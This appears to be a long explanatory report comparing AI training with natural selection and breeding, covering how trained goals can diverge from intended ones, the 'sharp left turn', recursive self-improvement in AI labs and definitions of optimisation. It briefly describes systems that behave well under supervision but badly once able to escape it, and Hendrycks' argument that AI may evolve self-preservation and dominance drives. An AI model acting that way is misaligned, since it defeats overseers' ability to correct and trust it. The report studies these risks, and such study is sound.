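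Developers can tell the two robots apart by moving the exit, and nobody ran a comparable test on our ancestors. But developers have to think of a difference before they can test for it, and some differences are hard to test. For example, a system might behave well under supervision and badly once it was powerful enough to escape supervision. Developers can't safely create that situation, and a capable system might recognise an imitation of it.

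When several inner mechanisms fit the training data, the outcome depends on which one the search tends to find. The optimist in the dialogue expects a model trained to predict text to do so without acquiring a further goal, because networks tend to learn simple functions. But the simplest rule isn't always the intended one; for example, "go to the top right" is simpler than "find the exit".

Pessimists argue that if a good future required getting 100 bits of an AI system's goals right, a random choice would succeed about once in 10³⁰ tries. Optimists doubt that the goals need to be so precise. Training supplies far more than 100 bits, but they help only if they come from situations where the possible goals lead to different behaviour. For example, training on a billion mazes with the exit in the top right corner gives no information about whether the system's goal is to reach the exit or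 the corner.

In the discussion that CuriousApe11 started, Byrnes accepts that a system trained by reinforcement learning won't necessarily make the reward its goal, or even know what the reward is. Evolution is a good example of this, but Byrnes thinks other examples would support the conclusion equally well.

### Selective breeding as a closer comparison

Some critics of the argument prefer to compare training with selective breeding, because developers choose the training data and the rewards much as a breeder chooses which animals reproduce and how they live. Dogs descend from wolves, and people have had considerable success in breeding them to be friendly. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* expects that dogs bred for intelligence as well as loyalty would stay roughly loyal even as they began to surpass us.

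The pessimist answers with two cases in which selection failed by producing the measured result through an unwanted route. When researchers selected insects for small group size, the insects began to eat larvae instead of having fewer young. When breeders selected the hens that laid the most eggs in each coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours less productive. Breeders could remove the advantage of bullying by selecting whole coops for total output, but they would first have to notice the problem.

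Unmeasured traits can also change under selection. Breeding for a flat face has given bulldogs and pugs breathing problems. A tiger's orange coat is conspicuous to us but hides it from deer, which barely distinguish orange from green. Similarly, training might improve everything developers check while changing something they don't.

Selective breeding is a better analogy for deliberate control than natural selection is, but it also has limits. Breeders work with existing traits in animals whose habits they know, whereas pretraining starts from random weights. Training can therefore go wrong in more ways, but it can also achieve far more, since nobody could breed an animal to speak perfect English. Dog breeding also provides no evidence about behaviour beyond human control, because no breed has become more capable than its breeders.

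Dan Hendrycks makes a different argument, which Boudry and Friederich discuss in *The Selfish Machine?*. He expects AI systems to evolve by natural selection and so to acquire drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. Because the AI systems would be the evolving population, his argument doesn't require gradient descent to resemble evolution.

### What Yudkowsky and Soares concede

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the two processes differ greatly. They don't expect gradient descent to produce humanlike motives even in a copy of our ancestors' environment, and they doubt that evolution would produce them again if it restarted from around the jellyfish stage. They also caution against general biological analogies, such as saying that language models are at an insect or small-mammal stage.

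Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the differences could explain why the language models of 2024 seemed shallow. Gradient descent can learn far more patterns than natural selection, judging by the estimates of bits per generation, but the network can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence for each token. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with about four sequential operations each, or roughly 500 per token. They guess that the model relied largely on a huge collection of fairly shallow patterns.

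They concede that natural selection can sometimes find more fundamental improvements than gradient descent can, because gradient descent has to work within a fixed design. But engineers can change the design between training runs, so this limitation applies to gradient descent more than to AI development as a whole.

They call their account of shallowness a wild guess, and in August 2025 they found the newest models less shallow than those of 2024. The limit of 500 operations also applies only to a single token. A model that writes out 10,000 tokens of reasoning can perform about 5 million operations in sequence, because each token can build on earlier ones.

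*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* argues that any method of growing a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people), even one with no parallel in biology, is likely to run into complications. Its conclusion about goals therefore doesn't depend on AI systems acquiring drives like those of animals. The paper compares AI developers to natural selection rather than to engineers who design a machine from first principles. Because its claim covers any method, it is less vulnerable to the differences between evolution and training, but evolution also provides less of the evidence for it. Researchers have to study AI systems to learn how often training goes wrong and how badly.

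### The argument about speed

Some writers expect AI systems to make a sudden jump in ability that outpaces the methods for keeping them safe. They call this a "sharp left turn". The argument from evolution, as Pope describes it, runs roughly as follows:

1. Evolution built human brains through slow genetic change.
2. Human abilities then grew enormously in too short a time for much further genetic change.
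3. Training is also a slow outer process that may build a faster learner inside the system.
4. AI abilities may therefore suddenly outrun training.

Pope accepts that the human jump happened but attributes it to culture, which passes some of each generation's knowledge to the next. Nearly all of what other animals learn dies with them, so only genetic changes accumulate.

Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn survives in culture, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes. This estimate treats one brain update as equal to one generation of selection. If selection instead gained 600 bits per generation, the upper bound given earlier for humans, and each brain update gained only one bit, culture would still advance about 200 times as fast.

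The claim about animals is too strong, because some of them have culture too. Young chimpanzees, for example, learn to use tools by watching others. It is harder to explain why human culture kept accumulating. Byrnes suggests that early humans had little reason to share ideas until others listened, or to listen until others shared. AI developers don't have this problem, since they can train a model on existing human knowledge from the start. But if a small change in the brain made cumulative culture possible, humans would still be an example of a small internal change having a very large effect.

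Premise 3 is the weakest. Pope argues that for AI to repeat the human jump by the same mechanism, developers would have to let an inner learner take about a billion steps for every step of the outer search, and then delete that learner. They have no reason to waste so much computation. Pope cites one method with an inner and an outer loop in which the inner loop used 10 to 40 times as much computation. Later work got about the same performance with almost all of the inner loop removed.

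Developers usually train each new model from scratch, but reusing the computation from earlier models wouldn't produce a comparable jump. If each model uses ten times as much computation as the one before, all the earlier models together use only about 11% as much as the newest.

Pope concludes that evolution provides no evidence about how fast AI will develop once we know what caused the human jump and that this cause is absent in AI. In a comment on *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Pope also rejects attempts to defend evolution as an informative analogy for other aspects of AI. The reasoning about speed is valid, but someone who thinks Pope's account of culture is only probably right should still give the human case a little weight.

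Pope allows that AI could progress very quickly by other routes, such as AI systems doing AI research, which the next section covers. A comment on Pope's essay raises the related possibility that AI could improve without new data. Mathematicians locked in a building with pens and paper can still make discoveries, and AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, kept improving with more training. Language models in 2023 had no comparable ability. They have since improved through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so this ability may arrive gradually, starting with the subjects where answers are easiest to check.

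### Which conclusions survive under each mapping

| Training corresponds to | Conclusion about goals | Conclusion about speed |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution (Buckman) | Training for a goal need not produce it, with human evolution as a loose example | A jump is possible if learning from separate sessions starts to accumulate |
| Learning during a lifetime (Byrnes, Pope) | Training for a goal need not produce it, with human learning from rewards as the example | The human jump gives little reason to expect one in AI |
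| Selective breeding | Selection can produce wanted behaviour, with side effects on traits nobody checks | No evidence either way |

The modest conclusion about goals holds under every mapping because it requires only that different inner mechanisms can earn the same reward. None of the mappings shows that a mismatch is inevitable or how large it would be.

The conclusion about speed depends more on which AI process human learning is mapped to. If human learning corresponds to in-context learning, AI systems do lose most of what they learn when each session ends. Culture would then correspond to notes that carry over between sessions, or to training on earlier sessions. The size of any jump would depend on how much the systems learned in those sessions beyond what their weights already contained. Since developers can already save useful outputs and train on them, the change could also be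 gradual.

*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* describes a way to keep part of the lesson from human evolution without relying on generations. Byrnes replaces evolution with an imaginary designer called Ev, who sets up the first humans and then leaves them alone for 100,000 years. The danger comes from the long period without supervision. Ev's humans therefore have little in common with a model whose developers check and correct it throughout training, but much more with one that keeps learning unchecked for a long time after release.

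## Search processes that improve themselves

AI progress could become very fast if AI systems did the research that produces better AI systems. That would depend on whether the research is recursively self-improving. A search process has this property if its results change how it searches, and each change makes further changes of this kind easier to find. A search for better bridge designs lacks it, however good the bridges get, because a bridge plays no part in finding the next design.

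METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, notes that some people use the term for any feedback from a model's abilities to its own improvement. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for a process that runs without people. The definition above requires feedback but leaves open how strong it is and whether people take part.

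### One-off, fading and compounding gains

In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky uses money to explain the difference between a one-time improvement and one that compounds. Someone who earns $100,000 a year buys a bond that pays $500 a year and spends the payments. Their income rises once, to $100,500, and stays there. Someone who holds $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest has 4% more each year, or about $148,000 after ten years. Yudkowsky compares the single bond to a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) that optimises its own code. The compiler becomes faster, but running it on itself again brings no further gain.

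To test whether a search's results feed back into its speed, we can imagine giving it better results than it has found so far and ask whether it would then search faster. Similarly, an unexpected $10,000 raises the later income of someone who invests half of any windfall, but hardly changes the later income of someone who buys the same $100 bond every year regardless.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the usual growth equation for AI systems that help to improve AI:

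dA/dt = kAʳ

Here A is the ability of the system that does the searching, k is a constant, and r sets how strongly ability affects the rate of improvement. The table starts from A = 1 with k = 0.1 per year.

| Type of feedback | After 2 years | After 10 years | After 19 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (r = 0) | 1.20 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| One-off gain (r = 0, k raised once by 20%) | 1.24 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Repeated gains that fade (r = 0.5) | 1.21 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
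| Compounding at a steady rate (r = 1) | 1.22 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Compounding at a rising rate (r = 1.5) | 1.23 | 4.0 | 400 |

With r = 0.5, the system improves faster in absolute terms as it becomes more able, but its growth rate falls from 10% a year to about 5%. With r = 1.5, A would become infinite after 20 years, so the equation must stop being realistic before then. After two years, the system with the one-off gain is ahead of all the others, so early speed is a poor guide to later improvement.

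According to a later summary of his essay *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky expected a process that is good at improving other processes to either stall or take off when turned on itself, and thought anything like human-scale progress extremely unlikely. The equation alone doesn't support this, because every r between 0 and 1 gives growth that continues indefinitely at a falling rate. The claim needs a separate reason to think that real processes rarely have an r in that range.

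The equation also leaves out how long each round of improvement takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that A can't become infinite in a finite time if every round has the same length, however large the gains. If each round doubles A and takes six months, A grows fourfold every year. Infinitely many rounds could fit into one year only if they shortened without limit, for example from six months to three, then to one and a half. Training runs and physical experiments would have to shorten in the same way.

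### Natural selection and its own search rule

Natural selection searches through mutation, inheritance and differences in reproduction, and it produces organisms. A cat's anatomy is far more complicated than this search rule, but hardly any of that anatomy affects how evolution searches.

Yudkowsky argues in *Life's Story Continues* (2008) that evolution's products have rarely changed how evolution searches. Most major innovations instead brought new designs within its reach. Neurons, for instance, may have made large moving animals possible, but mutation and selection continued as before. His standard example of an exception is sex, and he thinks little else of this kind happened between the first sexually reproducing animals and humans.

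Sex was a large exception, because in MacKay's model recombination lets selection gain information much faster and maintain more of it. As a commenter named Jeff summarises the model, selection can maintain a genome of at most on the order of 1/m sites without recombination and 1/m² with it, where m is the chance of a copying error at each site. With one error per 100 million sites, those limits are about 100 million and 10 quadrillion sites.

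Yudkowsky argues that changes that speed up evolution are rare because natural selection lacks foresight. Even if a change would speed up evolution over the next thousand generations, it disappears unless it helps its carriers within the next few. One reader replied that long-term benefits often have short-term versions. Parasites adapt to common genotypes, so sexual reproduction, which makes offspring differ from their parents, may help them escape their parents' parasites. Sex could then spread because it protects the next generation, and speed up evolution as a side effect.

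Biologists call a lineage's capacity to produce useful heritable variation its evolvability. (Valiant used the same word for a property of targets.) If evolvability itself evolves, the products of natural selection affect how natural selection searches.

**Mutation rates.** Suppose one bacterium in 10,000 has a DNA repair defect that makes it mutate 100 times as fast. About 1% of beneficial mutations then arise in these cells. Bacteria that divide without recombining pass on their whole genome, so each time a beneficial mutation takes over the population, there is about a 1% chance that the repair defect takes over with it. If the share of defective cells stays the same between takeovers, the defect will more likely than not have spread after about 70 of them. Six of Lenski's twelve *E. coli* populations evolved much higher mutation rates. In a sexual population, recombination soon separates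 the defect from the mutations it caused, so the defect is much less likely to spread this way.

In *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability* (1996), Günter Wagner and Lee Altenberg argued that evolvability depends on how genes map onto traits, and that this mapping can itself evolve. Suppose a mutation improves a wolf's legs but also alters ten other traits, with an even chance of harming each. Only one such mutation in 1,024 does no harm. If development is modular, so that the mutation alters only two other traits, one in four does no harm. Selection can favour modular development without foresight, for example when the legs need to change while the eyes and heart need to stay as they are.

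Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry compared evolution with learning in *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016). If selection repeatedly favours two traits together, it can strengthen the connections between the genes that control them, much as training strengthens connections in a neural network. Later mutations then tend to change both traits at once. In a lineage that often needed longer front and hind legs together, a single mutation might lengthen all four. This answers part of the objection about foresight, because a trained network also handles examples it has not seen. But the connections help only where new environments resemble old ones, and they would get in the way if the lineage now needed long hind legs and short front ones.

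This work weakens Yudkowsky's claim that little changed in evolution's search between the first sexual animals and humans, though how much depends partly on definitions. A change in development alters which designs lie one mutation away, and we can describe this change either as a new set of nearby designs or as a new search rule. Yudkowsky acknowledges this problem for cells, where he calls the choice a matter of taste.

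There is much less evidence that improvements in evolvability compound. Recombination helps any useful gene spread, including genes that affect mutation or development, so it could make further improvements easier. But a high mutation rate also produces more harmful mutations, and selection can favour a lower rate once beneficial mutations become scarce. Fitness gains in Lenski's populations have become smaller over time, even where mutation rates rose. Natural selection therefore seems to produce rare, large one-off gains and many smaller ones that fade.

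### Learning the update rule

Gradient descent uses the same update rule throughout a run. Optimisers such as Adam adjust their step sizes based on past gradients, but the formula for the adjustment doesn't change. The weights determine where the search is and which gradients are computed, but they don't affect the rule.

Even so, the weights produced by training can make later training easier. Evolution strategies could fine-tune pretrained language models with small populations, but small populations did poorly in Sarkar and colleagues' pretraining experiment. Pretraining seems to place the weights where many useful changes are nearby. This resembles evolvability in a lineage, and in both cases one can ask whether the rule has changed or only the starting point.

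A second search can also adjust the rule from outside. Suppose the loss is (w − 3)² and w = 5, so that one step with a learning rate of η leaves a loss of (2 − 4η)². With η = 0.1, the loss after the step is 2.56. Its slope with respect to η is −12.8, so a higher learning rate would reduce it further. Gradient descent on η, with a step size of 0.01, raises η to 0.228, and a step from the same starting point then leaves a loss of 1.18. Someone still had to choose the 0.01. A third search could adjust that number, but it would need its own rule.

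Learned optimisers replace the whole update formula with a trained model. In *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (2016), Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues gave the gradient for each weight to a small recurrent network, which returned the change to make to that weight. They trained this network using ordinary gradient descent, with a fixed formula, by backpropagating through the training runs it controlled. It beat standard optimisers on tasks like those it had trained on, but failed when they changed the activation function in the network it was optimising.

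In 2021, Luke Metz and colleagues trained learned optimisers without a hand-designed one. They started with a population of randomly initialised optimisers and used them to train one another. Progress was slow at first, then sped up as the optimisers got better at training each other. This meets the definition of recursive self-improvement, because each improved optimiser helped to find the next. People still chose the optimisers' architecture, the practice tasks and the procedure that selected among the population.

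Lion came from a search over programs. Leaving out a term that shrinks the weights, its rule is

w ← w − η × sign(β₁m + (1 − β₁)g)

m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g

where g is the current gradient, m a running average of past gradients, and β₁ and β₂ constants. Every weight moves by the same distance, η, whether its gradient is 0.001 or 5. Chen and colleagues reported that Lion matched or beat Adam-type optimisers on a range of image and language tasks. The evolutionary search that found Lion didn't use it to search, so a better optimiser didn't make the search better at finding another. The same is true of AutoML-Zero. For the process that found it, Lion was a one-off result.

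In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), Junhyuk Oh and colleagues learned a rule for reinforcement learning. A separate network, the meta-network, received an agent's predictions, actions and rewards, and set targets for the agent to move towards. Many agents learned to play different games under this rule, and the researchers backpropagated through the agents' learning to improve the meta-network. The resulting rule beat hand-designed ones on the standard set of Atari games and also did well on tasks that were not used to discover it. The researchers chose the games, the form of the rule and the method for training the meta-network, and these stayed the same.

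### Systems that work on their own code

Some newer systems use their results to improve the process that produced them. AlphaEvolve, which uses Google's Gemini models to suggest changes to programs, found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that this made one component of Gemini's training code 23% faster and shortened Gemini's total training time by 1%.

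The loop therefore runs from Gemini to AlphaEvolve, to the training code, and back to a later Gemini model. But the two figures imply that the component took only about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would save no more than that. During an AlphaEvolve run, the weights of the Gemini models, the tests that scored each program and the overall evolutionary method stayed fixed. People also had to choose the problem and put the result into use.

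The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) is a coding agent that rewrites its own program. A coding agent is a language model with software that lets it edit files and run tests. The agent proposes changes to that software, and each new version attempts a set of coding problems. The system keeps an archive of working versions, not only the best ones, and picks the parents of later versions from it. Its score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

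Ordinary evolutionary search over tools could also have raised the scores, so the researchers ran a version in which a fixed agent proposed all the changes. That version improved less, which suggests that improved agents were better at making further improvements. However, the language model's weights, the tests and the way of choosing parents never changed. A fixed model probably limits what better tools can achieve.

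The design also relies on the system's task and the work of changing itself both being coding, so that getting better at one helps with the other. An agent that got better at reviewing poetry would not become better at changing itself as a result. *Hyperagents* (2026), by a group that includes some of the same researchers, addresses this by letting the system edit the procedure that proposes changes as well as the part that does the task. The underlying language model is still fixed.

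The AI company Anthropic tests how well its Claude models can speed up code that trains a small AI model. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, reports that the average speed-up rose from about 3 times with a model from May 2025 to about 52 times with one from April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Companies have already heavily optimised their large-scale training code, so they can't expect a similar speed-up there.

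In one experiment, Claude agents looked for ways to get a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. Two human researchers closed about 23% in a week. The agents proposed and tested their own ideas over 800 hours in total, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

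### How strong the feedback is in AI laboratories

Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and says it hasn't reached this point. However, Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026. The typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality and almost certainly overstate the gain. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was about four times as much output with Claude as without AI, which Anthropic also considers somewhat too high.

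People still choose most of the goals. To test Claude's judgement on smaller decisions, Anthropic picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful turn, and asked models for the next step. Another Claude model judged the best model's suggestion to be better than the researcher's choice in 51% of cases in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because the researchers had gone wrong in every case, these results don't show that Claude has better judgement overall.

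These figures concern work inside a company, and faster work need not produce equally fast progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model the link between them. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Ability becomes self-accelerating, as with r above 1, if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

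1. **The return to research.** This is the growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth in research effort. Efficiency is the inverse of the computation needed to train a model to a given level. Both seem to have roughly tripled each year, which gives a value of 1.
2. **The effect of capability on research.** This is the proportional rise in research effort for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. Nobody has measured it well.
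3. **The effect of efficiency on capability.** Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 raises the index by roughly 6.5 points.

The second quantity therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per point. To estimate it, Cunningham and colleagues took the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported and spread it over the 16 points gained since early 2025. This comes to about 9% per point and gives a product of about 0.56. In this model, an outside improvement of 1% in efficiency leads to a further 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on until the feedback dies out, for a total gain of about 2.3%.

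The estimate of 9% is probably too high, because researchers' work is only one input to progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. If an input's share of spending measures its importance, as their model assumes, quadrupling researchers' work multiplies total research effort by only the cube root of 4, or about 1.6, which is 3% per point. Large gains for individual researchers can therefore fit with Anthropic's later finding of no sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI.

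The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also mention an estimate that algorithmic efficiency across the whole development process grows tenfold each year. Using that figure and keeping everything else unchanged lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% estimate exceeds. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold again. They quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months.

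The feedback may also be getting stronger, since recent models help researchers far more than the early ones did. But even a product above 1 may not last. Suppose two necessary parts of training each use half of the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, and improving it further can't bring the total below 50. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations growth spurts. They think AI is likely to help most where results are easy to check, as with faster code, and less with new network designs, which are expensive to test.

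*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more dramatic result from stronger assumptions. Its model includes a loop through the economy, in which higher output pays for more research. In the simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. This result is compatible with a feedback product below 1 today, because no laboratory has fully automated its software research. In METR's note, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

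### The optimiser and the system around it

Gradient descent does the training in all these laboratories, but the feedback runs through the models, engineers, computers and tests around it. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, therefore treats self-improvement as a property of the whole research system. In his model, each gain in capability leads to another gain R times as large in the next development cycle, where

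R = χa/σ

Here a is the rise in research productivity that one extra unit of capability could bring, χ is the share of this rise that survives testing, review and integration, and σ is how quickly research gets harder as capability grows. Suppose a is 0.5, χ is 0.6 and σ is 0.4. Then R is 0.75, and each gain leads to a smaller one. If the laboratory reviews and adopts AI-written work more efficiently, χ can rise to 0.9 without any change to the model or its training algorithm. R is then 1.125, and the gains start to grow.

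In the simplest version of Burtsev's model, more computers or staff speed up progress but leave R unchanged. Progress can therefore be rapid without self-amplification, and a self-amplifying system can progress at an ordinary pace at first. The amplification ends if research gets hard enough. With χa fixed at 6, R falls from 3 to 0.6 as σ rises from 2 to 10.

The system that improves itself can be larger than one laboratory. If each gain in a laboratory leads to a further gain there 0.8 times as large, the laboratory cannot sustain growth alone. But if two such laboratories share papers or tools, so that each gain in one also leads to a gain 0.3 times as large in the other, equal gains in both grow by a factor of 1.1 per cycle.

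Recursive self-improvement is therefore not a property of gradient descent itself, and comparing its update rule with mutation and selection can't show whether AI progress will compound. In biology, too, the feedback depends on how organisms develop and inherit their genes as well as on selection. The learned optimisers that trained one another come closest to improving themselves, though within limits that people set. The feedback in AI laboratories is real, but current estimates mostly describe gains that fade.

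## How the comparison depends on the definition of optimisation

So far, this report has used "optimisation" loosely to mean any process that reliably moves an objective in one direction. Researchers don't agree on a stricter definition. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the AI researcher Evan Hubinger called optimisation notoriously difficult to define. Four definitions from work on AI differ on which processes count as optimisation and which of them optimises most strongly.

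We can test the definitions of optimisation on a network with a single unit, which predicts y as ax + b. The data follow y = 2x + 1 exactly, and the inputs have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the average squared error is (a − 2)² + (b − 1)². Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and evolution strategies (ES) each train a copy of the network until this error is 0.01. Suppose SGD takes 50 steps, and ES takes 50 iterations with 20 candidates in each.

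The third case is a population of mice with fur 10 mm long on average. The climate turns colder, which makes 14 mm the best length, and after 100 generations the average is 13.5 mm.

### Hitting a small target

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, measures an optimisation process by how unlikely its result would be by chance:

power in bits = log₂(1/P)

Here P is the probability that a random outcome is at least as good as the one the process achieved. If there are eight equally likely outcomes and the process reaches the second best, P is 2/8 and the power is 2 bits.

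For the network, a random outcome could mean drawing both weights evenly from −10 to 10. The weights with a loss of at most 0.01 form a circle of radius 0.1, which fills about one part in 12,700 of that square. SGD and ES therefore both score 13.6 bits. For the mice, a random outcome could mean the change that genetic drift alone would cause. If drift would leave the average normally distributed around 10 mm with a standard deviation of 1 mm, a result between 13.5 and 14.5 mm has a chance of about 1 in 4,400, which makes 12.1 bits. (These bits describe the result, not the information that selection adds to the genome, which an earlier section estimated.)

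The scores depend heavily on the baseline distribution. If the random weights range from −100 to 100, the network's score rises to 20.3 bits even though the training is the same. In a model with 7 billion weights, widening every range tenfold while the target stays the same size adds 23 billion bits to the score. A mouse population a quarter as large would drift twice as far, so the same fur would score only 5.2 bits.

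In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky writes that the baseline should give the probabilities of outcomes in the absence of optimisation, which can be hard to work out. A short fine-tuning run on a language model is credited only with its own improvement if the baseline is the pretrained model, but also with all of pretraining if the baseline is random weights. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) thinks choosing the baseline is essentially the whole problem.

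The measure also uses only the order of the outcomes, so it doesn't show whether the best is slightly or vastly better than the second best. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for a version that accounts for the size of these differences without depending too much on how bad the worst outcome is, but doesn't find one.

The formula doesn't include the amount of computation the search used. If a gradient takes as much computation as three evaluations, SGD used the equivalent of 150 evaluations and ES used 1,000. Random guessing would need about 12,700 on average and would also score at least 13.6 bits. A reader of *Optimization* pointed out that the "best" algorithm by such a measure is usually an exhaustive search.

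Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected in the same discussion that the size of a target is a poor guide to how hard it is to find. A tiny target is easy to reach if a smooth slope leads to it. Suppose the network's weights could start anywhere from −3,000 to 3,000. Reaching the target then counts as about 30 bits of optimisation, but gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.05 gets there in about 100 steps. Finding which subset of 30 inputs determines a parity function also counts as 30 bits, but in that case the score gives no slope to follow.

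Yudkowsky replied that power, difficulty and intelligence are separate. He defines intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used. By this measure, SGD is ahead of ES in the example, at 0.09 bits per evaluation against 0.014. He also calls evolution stupid by human standards, because engineers use far less time and material than a global ecosystem. Placing the mice on this scale would require deciding how many network evaluations a mouse's life is equivalent to, and there is no obvious way to do that.

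### Reaching the same end despite disturbance

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from any starting point in a much larger set, the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way.

Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent on (x² − 2)², starting from x = 1. If someone changes x to 3 while the program is running, it takes longer but reaches the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change. Billiard balls don't qualify as an optimising system, because moving one mid-shot changes where they all stop.

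Both training runs pass this test. If someone resets the weights to −7 and 9 halfway through, SGD and ES both bring them back towards 2 and 1. Neither has a clear advantage on this smooth loss. On a loss with flat steps, ES could recover from some places where SGD would not move.

The mice also qualify while the new climate lasts. If trappers took most of the thick-furred mice, average fur thickness would fall and then rise again, provided enough heritable variation remained. The basin is limited, though, because a sudden, severe cold could kill every mouse before the population adapted.

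The two kinds of process differ in which disturbances they survive. Flint distinguishes systems that contain a separate engine of optimisation, such as a robot moving a vase, from systems such as trees, where no separate part does the optimising. In training, the engine is the program, and one wrong bit in it can stop the run or increase the loss. The mice have no such engine, so if half of them died at random, the survivors would probably continue to adapt. Natural selection is therefore the strongest of the three when judged by resistance to damage.

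Training is easier to redirect than evolution. Flint calls a system retargetable if a microscopic change gives it a new target without weakening it. Changing a few numbers in memory could make the network learn y = 5x − 3 instead, whereas changing the best fur length for the mice would require a change in the weather or in how they live.

This definition also counts a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley as optimisation. Flint considers it weak optimisation because few kinds of disturbance leave the result unchanged. *Defining optimization* lists such cases as a difficulty, since most people are interested in optimisation because it is unusual or impressive.

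### Selection among options and control of one path

Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, argues that the word "optimisation" covers two activities. In selection, a process tries options, gets feedback on each and eventually outputs one, and only that final choice matters. In control, a system such as a heat-seeking missile follows a single path. It can't go back and try another, and each decision affects which options are available later.

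ES is a clear case of selection, because it builds 20 candidate networks per iteration and scores each one. Demski also counts SGD as selection, although it examines only one set of weights at a time and uses the gradient to choose the next. Deciding where to look next has an element of control, since each evaluation uses computation that the search can't recover. But a developer can return to a saved copy of the weights if training goes badly, and the poor networks tried along the way harm nobody.

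A population of mice can't return to an earlier generation the way a program can return to a saved copy. Every generation has to survive in the cold, even if it is still badly adapted, and what it eats or destroys changes the conditions for the next. Demski calls natural selection "obviously a selection process" but notes that it looks more like an online algorithm, whose performance matters at every moment. The need for every generation to survive helps to explain why fitness valleys are a greater obstacle to a population than to a program that can keep poor candidates for as long as its user likes.

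Demski doesn't rank processes by strength and is unsure whether the distinction between selection and control separates kinds of process or kinds of analysis. A chess program controls the course of one game and selects among thousands of moves in its calculations, so both analyses apply to it.

### Searching by an explicit objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the narrowest definition. A system is an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or similar options for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. The definition depends on the system's internal algorithm, so good results aren't enough. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because its designer did the searching.

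If an optimiser must search through options and contain the objective it uses to score them, SGD and ES both qualify, because each searches through weights and its program contains the loss. The trained network doesn't qualify, because it multiplies, adds and returns a number without comparing options. A larger network could learn to compare plans by an objective of its own, which Hubinger and colleagues call mesa-optimisation.

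"Risks from Learned Optimization" treats evolution as an optimiser "to a first approximation", with genetic fitness as its objective, though a footnote says the analogy probably won't survive intense scrutiny. Taken strictly, the paper's definition excludes an evolving population of mice, because neither the animals nor their surroundings contain a representation of fitness that guides a search. It also excludes plants, which Demski compares to very complex thermostats but Flint counts as optimising systems.

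| Definition | SGD | ES | Mice | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small target, in bits | 13.6 bits | 13.6 bits | 12.1 bits | SGD and ES tie; their lead over the mice depends on the baselines |
| Bits divided by cost | 0.09 per evaluation | 0.014 per evaluation | No common unit | SGD, compared with ES |
| Same end despite disturbance | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a steady climate | The mice, if damage to the process counts |
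| Selection or control | Selection | Selection | Selection, with features of control | No ranking |
| Search by an explicit objective | Yes | Yes | Not strictly | No ranking |

### Whether natural selection has an objective

The obvious candidate for natural selection's objective is mean fitness. The geneticist Ronald Fisher seemed to support this in 1930 with his fundamental theorem of natural selection, which states that natural selection raises mean fitness at a rate equal to the heritable (more exactly, additive genetic) variance in fitness. Suppose half of an asexual population leaves 1.1 offspring each and the other half leaves 0.9. Mean fitness is 1 and the variance is 0.01. In the next generation the fitter type makes up 55% of the population, so mean fitness rises to 1.01, a gain equal to the variance.

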